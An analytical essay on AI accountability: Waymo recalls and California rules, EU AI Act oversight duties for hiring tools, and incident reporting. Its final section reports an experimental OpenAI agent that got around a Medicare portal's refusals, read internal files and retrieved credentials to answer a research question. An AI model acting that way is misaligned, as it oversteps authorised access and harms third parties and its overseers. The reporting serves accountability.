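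The school district in Austin, Texas, had the best evidence, because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. By early December it had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing in front of it.

Waymo traced the fault to its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, explains that a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), it applied to software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release.

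Unlike an ordinary recall, a software recall does not require anyone to bring a car to a garage. Waymo owned every affected vehicle and had updated them all before it filed the report, so the recall itself changed nothing in the cars. But it committed the company to a written description of the defect and the remedy, which NHTSA could later use to check the results.

Austin's schools had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed the updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But violations continued after the recall, and Austin's count had reached 23 by late January, Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those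 happened before 20 August, the fault was also older than the software that Waymo recalled.

Waymo argued in its defence that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars handled school buses better than people do. The second claim is plausible, since in a case on 12 January 2026 that the NTSB examined, only one of the six vehicles that passed a stopped bus was a Waymo. But a fault in Waymo's software affects thousands of cars, so it is a wider problem than one human driver's bad habit, which a police officer can deal with by ticketing that driver.

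In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

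That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. School buses hardly run in the summer, so the period includes only about five months of normal school traffic. A citation also requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car and someone to follow up. Most likely, the first fix failed at least partly and later changes helped. A regulator took about a year to ask the question formally, although footage from Austin's cameras had suggested the answer within weeks.

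California's DMV would have had more options than Austin's school district. The DMV's 2026 rules let it cut a company's operating hours, which would have achieved what the schools wanted. It can also immediately suspend any car whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Suspension would probably have done little here, since Waymo had installed its remedy before the recall began.

### What remote staff may decide

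California distinguishes two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver steers or brakes the car in real time. A remote assistant does not drive, but can respond to queries from the car, give it a new goal or tell it to come to a safe stop. Under the 2026 rules, both must be trained, able to immobilise the car and ready to follow instructions from emergency crews. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the DMV first proposed a dedicated permit for both, but the final rules require one only for remote drivers. Assistants need an ordinary driving licence, and the DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence is acceptable, so they can work abroad.

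The bus incident of 12 January shows how much a remote assistant's answer can matter. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Novi, Michigan. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

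In this case the software acted correctly and the human assistant overrode it. The design makes the assistant's job difficult, because the car asks only when the scene is unclear, and the assistant has to judge it through cameras from more than a thousand miles away. As one remedy, the car could act on "yes, keep waiting" at once, but require a second look, or a few seconds without flashing lights, before acting on a "no". That would delay some trips, but the delay seems acceptable near a school bus.

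The Assembly's summary of the new rules mentions no limit on how many cars one assistant may cover. A state senate bill, SB 1246, would add one, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. The right limit is hard to choose because many cars can need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help every five hours. On average, about seven cars need help at any moment, and ten assistants can usually cope. If a power cut leaves 300 cars needing help at the same moment, those ten assistants need an hour to help them all.

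Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a blackout turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo has since updated how its software handles dark traffic lights, which should reduce the number of questions, but something else may cause the next surge.

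Since 1 July 2026 companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an area within two minutes of receiving an official's electronic message. These duties began with complaints from San Francisco. In January 2023, three and a half years before the duties took effect, the city's transport authority warned the utilities commission about robotaxis that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. The legislature passed a law in 2024 in response to the city's public safety officials. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, October 2026) reports a further rule that penalises companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

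Companies must now also tell the DMV each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Previously, the department learned of such cases from social media and the news. But even California's rules would not have required a company to report the wrong answer in Austin, because the car did not get stuck, crash or malfunction. To find such errors, a regulator would need a sample of the questions that cars sent and the answers they received.

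### Tickets and the freeway ban

For years, police in California could stop a driverless car but had nobody to ticket, because a traffic citation goes on a human driver's record. Officers in San Bruno ran into this problem in 2025, when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the solution, a "notice of AV noncompliance" addressed to the manufacturer, which took effect on 1 July 2026.

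The notice is weaker than a ticket because it carries no fine and the rules do not specify what the DMV must do about it. The manufacturer has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous, and police do not have to send a copy themselves. After Cruise, it is odd to rely on a company to forward complaints about its own cars when the police could send the DMV a duplicate at almost no cost.

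The DMV's new power to impose partial restrictions has more force, and the department used it within seven months. Waymo had voluntarily stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars were handling construction zones badly. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. It resumed freeway rides later that year. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back.

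On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed that it had corrected the problem (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). Waymo then also withdrew from freeways in its other markets, where the order did not apply. Service on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

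In 2023 the DMV would have had to choose between asking Waymo to act voluntarily and shutting down a service that made a million trips a month. A regulator whose only sanction is a shutdown will hesitate to use it, and before 2026 the DMV had acted against just two companies. The freeway ban stopped only the dangerous part of the service.

It also exposed the same weakness as the school bus recall. Twice Waymo identified a fault, released a fix and kept operating, only for the fault to recur on public roads. Companies have a strong incentive to believe that their fixes work. The DMV now wants evidence before it reopens the freeways, which is a better rule, but it has not said how much evidence will be enough.

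### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo claims, based on its own figures, that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury. Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison in a journal in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles on surface streets. They based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes in the same cities and adjusted it for the areas where Waymo drives. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92 per cent rarer than the benchmark, and those involving other vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent rarer.

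The main methodological problem is that Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while many people never tell the police about a bruise or a sore neck. Researchers therefore estimate how many human crashes are missing from the records, and a higher estimate makes robotaxis look safer by comparison. If human drivers have 100 recorded injury crashes and robotaxis have 25 over the same distance, the reduction is 75 per cent. If the researchers assume that a third of human injury crashes go unreported, the human total becomes 150 and the reduction rises to 83 per cent.

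This affects how large the advantage is more than whether it exists. Waymo's estimate would have to be off by a very large factor for its cars to be as dangerous as human drivers on the streets it studied. Independent researchers should still repeat the calculation, because a company that chooses its own benchmark can make many small choices in its own favour.

There have been too few robotaxi deaths to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one for every 80 million miles driven. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 240 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was below the human average. Between 2021 and mid-2026, several companies together reported two fatalities and 218 injury crashes to NHTSA, but these totals do not show who was at fault.

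The comparison also depends on what the imaginary human driver would have done. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries, and Waymo reported that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. It also reported that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. That may well be right for a person driving at 17 miles per hour, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly because children were arriving at school, a crossing guard was on duty and parked cars blocked the view. NHTSA's investigation covers how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact.

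Crash statistics also omit problems that don't cause a crash, such as the school bus violations or a fire engine stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. A study of surface streets doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways, where Waymo has had to stop operating twice. The evidence supports letting the cars drive where they have a good record, but it doesn't justify trusting them equally elsewhere.

### What a general-purpose AI agent would lack

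California's rules work as well as they do partly because each robotaxi has a number plate and one company holds the permit, writes the software and answers for the result. Waymo could update all 3,067 recalled cars because it owned them. A general-purpose AI agent, by contrast, may combine one company's model with another's software and a third company's permissions, and the customer who gives it a task may be a fourth party. If the model's weights are public, nobody can update every copy.

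Harm from cars is also relatively easy to count. A collision leaves damage and usually a witness, and collisions can be measured per mile driven. Agents have no equivalent of the mile, since a task may be a calendar entry or a month of bookkeeping. In the logs, a wrongly refused refund looks much like a correct refusal. NHTSA missed the school buses, and regulators of agents would miss more, though they could still count some events, such as payments reversed or files restored from backup.

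Physical limits are the hardest feature to copy for other AI systems. The DMV could ban Waymo from freeways because a freeway is a definite place. "Legal advice" and "persuasion" have no such boundaries, so an agent with a web browser can move from one activity to another without software being able to detect the change. The closest substitutes are limits on tools, accounts and money. These can be strict, but they don't restrict the purposes for which the agent uses whatever it is allowed to access.

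Finally, California requires a permit for self-driving cars on public roads, so the state can stop them by suspending the permit. Most AI agents need no permit, so a regulator that wants to stop one has to find a law it has broken, and the agent keeps running in the meantime.

Some agents are more like robotaxis than others. The online shop's refund agent has a known deployer, output that can be counted, a spending limit and an off switch, so a regulator could supervise it in much the same way. But it would still lack an outside observer like Austin's school district, which could use its own cameras to see what happened without asking the company.

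## Legal duties after launch: the EU AI Act

Austin's school district could film Waymo's cars as they passed its buses, but a rejected job applicant can't see how an AI system ranked the candidates or who ranked highest. The EU's AI Act gives applicants a few rights, but it relies mainly on duties for the company that provides the system and the employer that uses it, because they can see more.

Suppose the developer of the job-ranking software from the sandbox example sells it to a supermarket chain. The developer is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties. The EU postponed most of those duties in July 2026, so this section largely describes how the law will work once they apply.

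### One hiring tool, seven duties

| Duty | Who acts | On what information | What an authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider builds it in | Events the software records automatically | Demand the logs and order changes |
| Human oversight (14) | Provider designs it | The tool's known limits and risks | Order changes or withdrawal |
| Deployer duties (26) | Employer | The provider's instructions and its own monitoring | Order corrections and fine the employer |
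| Impact assessment (27) | Mainly public bodies | The planned use and the people affected | Receive the results and act on a missing assessment |
| Post-market monitoring (72) | Provider | Data from employers and other sources | Demand the plan and order corrections |
| Complaints (85) | Anyone who suspects a breach | Whatever that person knows | Use the complaint in an investigation |
| Explanations (86) | Employer, when an applicant asks | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Apply national penalties |

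Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a hiring tool largely decides what to record. A useful log would include each applicant's score, the software version and whether a recruiter departed from the tool's ranking. Without a record of those departures, nobody could tell later whether human oversight had changed any results.

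The provider must keep the logs it controls, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out, and the employer must keep its own, both for at least six months. An applicant rejected in January who learns in September that the tool marked applicants down for career breaks may find that the log no longer exists.

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the tool in a form that lets the chain's staff understand its limits and notice when it behaves oddly. Staff must also be able to disregard or reverse a ranking and stop the system, according to the text on activemind.legal. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

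The employer has to find people to oversee the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires that they have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. Even if the provider builds an override button, only the supermarket can give a recruiter an hour to read the lowest-ranked applications.

The chain must also follow the instructions, check that any data it controls suits the tool's purpose, and monitor the tool. If it has reason to think normal use puts people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend the tool. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

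Our supermarket probably doesn't have to do the impact assessment. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city hospital that bought the same software would have to describe whom the software affects, what could go wrong and who would step in, then send the results to the authority, although the people it rejected would have no more at stake than those the supermarket rejects.

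Post-market monitoring matters because a single employer often has too few cases to detect discrimination. Suppose a store manager receives applications from 100 men and 100 women in a year and, using the tool, interviews 20 of the men and 14 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. If the provider sees the same rates across 100 stores, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse such data throughout the tool's life, but employers only have to pass information to the provider "where relevant".

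Checking for ethnic bias also requires sensitive data that employers are not normally allowed to use. The European Union's 2026 amendments, known as the omnibus, extended a narrow permission to deployers, who may process such data to detect and correct bias but are not obliged to.

Anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act for most products. The authority can demand documents and data, order a company to correct or withdraw the tool, and impose fines. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

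If the provider built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider instead, while the national authority still supervises the supermarket. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data and impose daily penalties until it complies. None of these powers gets the applicant an interview or compensation, so she has to rely on discrimination law and probably go to court.

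### What applies now and what does not

The omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements those systems must meet, and the duties of their providers and deployers.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Articles 12, 14, 26 and 27 for uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |
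| Articles 72, 85 and 86 | 2 August 2026, with little to apply to yet |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 |

The omnibus did not change the start date for monitoring, complaints and explanations, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives August 2026 for the right to an explanation. But that right covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a rejected applicant probably cannot use it yet. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which will include a template, isn't due until September 2027.

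A complaint can already be useful where another rule is in force. The Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment, so an applicant could report an interview tool that claims to detect emotions from candidates' faces. Data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it.

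Some hiring tools may stay outside the high-risk rules well after 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a clause that exempts systems already on the market by the start date unless their design changes significantly. According to the omnibus, one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to supermarkets for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

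The exemption gives providers a reason not to make large improvements. Its scope also depends heavily on what counts as a significant change in software that may change every month.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which are the models behind chatbots and many other products. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that enforcement of their providers' duties began on that date. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. If the ranking tool runs on such a model, the Commission can examine the model, but that would not show whether the supermarket's rankings treat women fairly.

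The omnibus weakened one duty that already applies. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. Now they must help staff develop that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26's stricter requirement for trained overseers has been postponed.

### Can a recruiter catch a discriminatory ranking?

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a suitable person with the right tools can reduce the risks that remain after other safeguards. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

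The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who used the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

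The professionals weren't necessarily careless. If a tool ranks a man above a woman with a similar CV, the recommendation looks much like a reasonable judgement between two close candidates. The pattern appears only across many decisions, as it did in Amsterdam, and a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time can't check for it. The decisions in the experiment had no real consequences, so they don't show exactly how the same people behave at work.

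Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. The CVs were matched for quality, but included names and affiliations that suggested the candidate's race. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no race, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the simulated AI's advice favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Some participants followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor.

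Because the candidates were equally good, participants who followed the AI did not choose worse ones. A recruiter might resist the AI more if a clearly stronger candidate were near the bottom of the list and she read that far. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

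Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. A recruiter may therefore help a lot when judging an unusual career but do harm when overruling an accurate prediction on a hunch.

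Making recruiters aware of automation bias may not stop it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must make awareness possible, but the employer, as deployer, controls the workload, the deadlines and what happens to recruiters who keep disagreeing with the software. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should require awareness of the bias when it could regulate the bias itself, and suggest that technical standards refer to current research.

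An authority also needs a way to tell good oversight from bad. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which need few resources but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which need many more and depend on the workplace. A checklist could confirm that the supermarket has trained its recruiters and that the override button works, but it could not show whether recruiters use the button when they should.

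The supermarket could test whether its recruiters catch mistakes by planting some, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands for its testers. If it slipped 40 plainly wrong rankings into their normal work and they caught 12, the catch rate would be 30 per cent, with a plausible range of about 18 to 45 per cent. This estimate is rough, but the authority would learn much more from it than from a training certificate. The exercise would not test for group discrimination, which requires the comparison of interview rates across stores.

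### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that allow governments to use algorithms if a person oversees them. Research suggests that people can't reliably provide this oversight. Green therefore argues that the policies create a false sense of security and legitimise flawed algorithms that officials might otherwise have to reject. He also argues that they shift blame from the agency that bought the system to the employee who approved its output.

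He proposes that institutions carry the burden instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In Amsterdam, this would have put the welfare recipients' objection to a vote before the city built its model.

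Green was writing about governments, and his argument needs some adjustment for a supermarket because the public doesn't vote on its hiring software. Oversight is also only one of the Act's conditions for selling a high-risk system, along with requirements on data quality, accuracy, robustness and risk management. But his main point still applies, because an employer can satisfy Article 26 by appointing qualified people without showing that they catch errors.

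There is better evidence that human oversight often fails, and that its success depends on the task, than that it never works. Vaccaro and colleagues found tasks on which people improved the result. Some criticism therefore goes too far, such as the claim in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that there is no evidence oversight works.

Another reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a separate layer around the task, with its own staff, technology and organisation. At the supermarket, an analyst could monitor both the software and its oversight by comparing interview rates every month and checking how often recruiters override the tool.

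The framework distinguishes three levels of success. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means finding and correcting bad outputs. Synergy, the most demanding level, means rejecting bad outputs and accepting good ones, ideally so that the person and the system together do better than either alone. A supermarket might easily manage a handover, by returning to manual sorting during a breakdown, and still fail at error detection.

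This answers Green only in part. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, which is close to his demand for evidence, but they have not tested whether organisations that adopt their framework catch more errors. They also agree that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible, but do not say what should happen then. Green says the agency should not use the algorithm. His default seems safer for a tool that affects thousands of people's chances of a job, at least until the employer can produce results from its own recruiters.

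### Language models as compliance judges

Evidence from recruiters is expensive to collect, so some developers propose using AI to measure compliance continuously. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) calls it a "compliance fiction" to assume that a system still complies months after passing a single assessment. Her open-source software, GovLLM, uses a panel of language models to score a system's answers while the system is in use. Each model specialises in one area, such as the AI Act, data protection or accessibility.

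The software calculates a weighted average of the scores and also sets a minimum for each criterion. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for transparency, 0.9 for data protection and 0.2 for accessibility, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its average is 0.76, but if the minimum for accessibility is 0.5, a model that keeps scoring like this is no longer used. When the judges disagree by more than a set amount, GovLLM refers the question to a person.

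Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 annotated pairs of prompts and answers. The models filled in yes-or-no checklists, and their judgements matched the annotations between 51.5 and 69.1 per cent of the time. Random guessing would match about half the time. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models would probably do better, but Dussert chose models that run on a single laptop so that organisations can avoid sending sensitive conversations to another company.

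Disagreement between judges is an attractive signal that a person should decide, though she has not yet tested it. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 69 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would disagree on about 64 per cent of questions, which people would then have to settle. When all three agreed, they would still be wrong about 8 per cent of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, they would agree more often, and fewer of their mistakes would reach a person.

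Shared blind spots are a danger in hiring. Dussert cites a 2025 study of 2,245 profiles across 24 occupations, in which Xu and colleagues found that language models favoured job applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality, with a measured bias of 67 to 82 per cent. If the ranking tool and its judge both run on models from the same family, the tool may prefer applicants who used a chatbot from that family, and the judge may fail to flag the bias.

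Another limitation is that GovLLM scores one answer at a time, so it can miss discrimination by a hiring tool whose rankings each look acceptable. To find the bias, the supermarket needs to compare interview rates across groups, which it can do in a spreadsheet without a judge model.

Practitioners are far from agreeing on the right evidence, as a debate on a Commission forum shows. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, argues that overseeing AI agents requires a recorded decision on every consequential action, with a measure of uncertainty. An estimated risk of 0.4 calls for more caution if the plausible range is 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is 0.35 to 0.45. He also recommends logs that reveal tampering. Sirkkavaara develops an open-source tool of this kind, so he has a stake in the debate.

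Remy Wehrung replied that the company should first explain why it gave one agent permission to read, export and delete data. He also warned that a compliance tool nobody can inspect moves the opacity from the model to the tool supervising it. Sirkkavaara agreed that such tools should be open to inspection, but answered that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders have only the company's word that the agent's permissions were sensible.

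People can learn how a judge works from its published code, but not how often it is right in a particular company. Measuring that requires regular checks on a random sample, as with Claude Code's classifier, here by people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. The measurement is continuous but hardly independent if the provider selects both the judge and the sample.

### Too heavy, or too dependent on the provider?

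The EU postponed the high-risk duties because they had proved harder to meet than lawmakers expected. It said that technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready, which added to the burden on companies. This complaint is reasonable, because a small provider told to design "appropriate" oversight, with no standard defining the term, has to pay a consultant to estimate what the law requires. The omnibus also simplified quality management for small companies and dropped the plan for a binding monitoring template, so that each provider can fit its monitoring to its own organisation.

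The opposite objection is that the authority learns most of what it knows from the company it supervises. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance before launch, because biometric systems are the only high-risk uses listed in the Act that may need an outside assessor. The provider also designs the oversight, writes the monitoring plan and analyses the results. In some other cases, a provider can conclude that its system isn't high-risk, although it must document and register that conclusion. California's experience with Cruise shows the risk of a regulator depending on a company's account of its own failure.

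Employers are supposed to monitor the system too, but many may not realise it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a consultant who prepares companies for the Act, reports that employers often dismiss these duties as "the vendor's job". If the supermarket sends no data, the provider can truthfully report that its monitoring found no problem.

Public equality bodies might fill the gap. The omnibus gives them access to documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary, and this helps if the documents contain the relevant comparison. Works councils and trade unions are closer to where the tool is used. Employers must inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that national laws and collective agreements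 may give workers stronger protection. But works councils and unions represent the people who work at the company, which leaves out rejected applicants.

Both objections can be right, because a duty may require a great deal of paperwork from a small company and still give an authority little it can verify. Cutting the paperwork would address only the first objection. Authorities could address the second by collecting some evidence themselves. EU product-safety law already lets them obtain products under a cover identity and test them, and researchers have long used pairs of fictitious applications to measure discrimination by human recruiters. An authority could buy the ranking tool, submit several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores. The test would cost the provider almost nothing and would not depend on the provider's report.

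## Incident reporting: OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the agency on 10 September. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

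The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. During training and evaluation, OpenAI asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, expecting it to use published statistics. When the model couldn't find the figure, it gained unauthorised access to the system, read internal files and source code, retrieved credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

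OpenAI's agents had also collected data from three other Australian government websites in June. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first called those visits "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Days later OpenAI disclosed that a New South Wales crime-statistics system had returned internal logs and configuration data. The company also said it was unclear how much of the material from a Victorian health system should have been accessible.

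The model was in one sense still in testing, since no customer was using it, but the test took place on the live internet and outsiders bore the consequences. Many legal duties begin only when a company puts a system on the market, so they are poorly suited to an event like this.

### Where the 83 days went

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australian time, and the dates below use the same time zone.

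| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Breach, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, 12 August at the latest | 54 days |
| Internal decision | Internal record | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | 29 days |
| Notification | Email sent | Agency staff read it, 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Escalation within government | Email sent | Prime minister's office informed, 19 September | 9 days |

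Detection took about two thirds of the 83 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, but found the breach only in a review of billions of past runs, which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company claims that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and triggered an urgent staff review. At the hearing, Kwon cited a later intrusion in New South Wales, which OpenAI had reported within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Although this was another intrusion, the quick report supports the company's claim about speed.

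OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives its models stored copies of web pages. If the block holds, it will do more to prevent break-ins than faster alarms would, because the models won't be able to reach live websites.

The portal's own defences could have shortened this stage from weeks to hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused the agent's requests before it found a way around the blocks. Security software can look for a series of refusals followed by unusual activity, although many such alarms would be false because automated programs constantly probe public websites. Services Australia evidently received no useful alarm, since it learned of the breach from an email. The portal was an old system, and GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) had already reported that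 auditors found the agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective".

In a 2026 advisory, the government told agencies to fix neglected security basics before buying the most advanced AI, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Kwon likewise suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sound, because other people will send agents with worse intentions, but OpenAI is also asking website owners to pay for protection against its own tests.

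The internal decision took another 29 days. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for their technical counterparts. During this period, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing the Guardian, reports that the company was criticised for not raising the breach at the meeting. It is not publicly known whether Altman had heard about it by then.

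Despite the extra weeks, the notice was inaccurate. The email of 10 September stated that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published 18 days later, OpenAI apologised for its response and listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In the meantime, a briefing for the responsible minister had repeated the earlier reassurance and rated the incident "low impact". An agency can immediately replace credentials it knows an intruder has, but it has little reason to hurry when told there is no evidence that they were accessed.

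OpenAI emailed its report to an address meant for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff began to validate the report on Monday 14 September, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day, more than five days after OpenAI sent the email. A phone call to the agency's 24-hour security operations centre might have saved most of that time.

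Communication within the government was also slow. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on the ninth day, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had involved it. The adviser expected that people would later ask when the institute had found out.

### Which laws required a report

Every reporting law needs a threshold, or regulators would drown in trivial reports. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold by the harm. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

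- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a "critical safety incident" as covering physical injury or death caused by loss of control of a model, or by tampering with or theft of its weights. The term also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts too, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same definition.

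| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system on the EU market | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | August 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or later |
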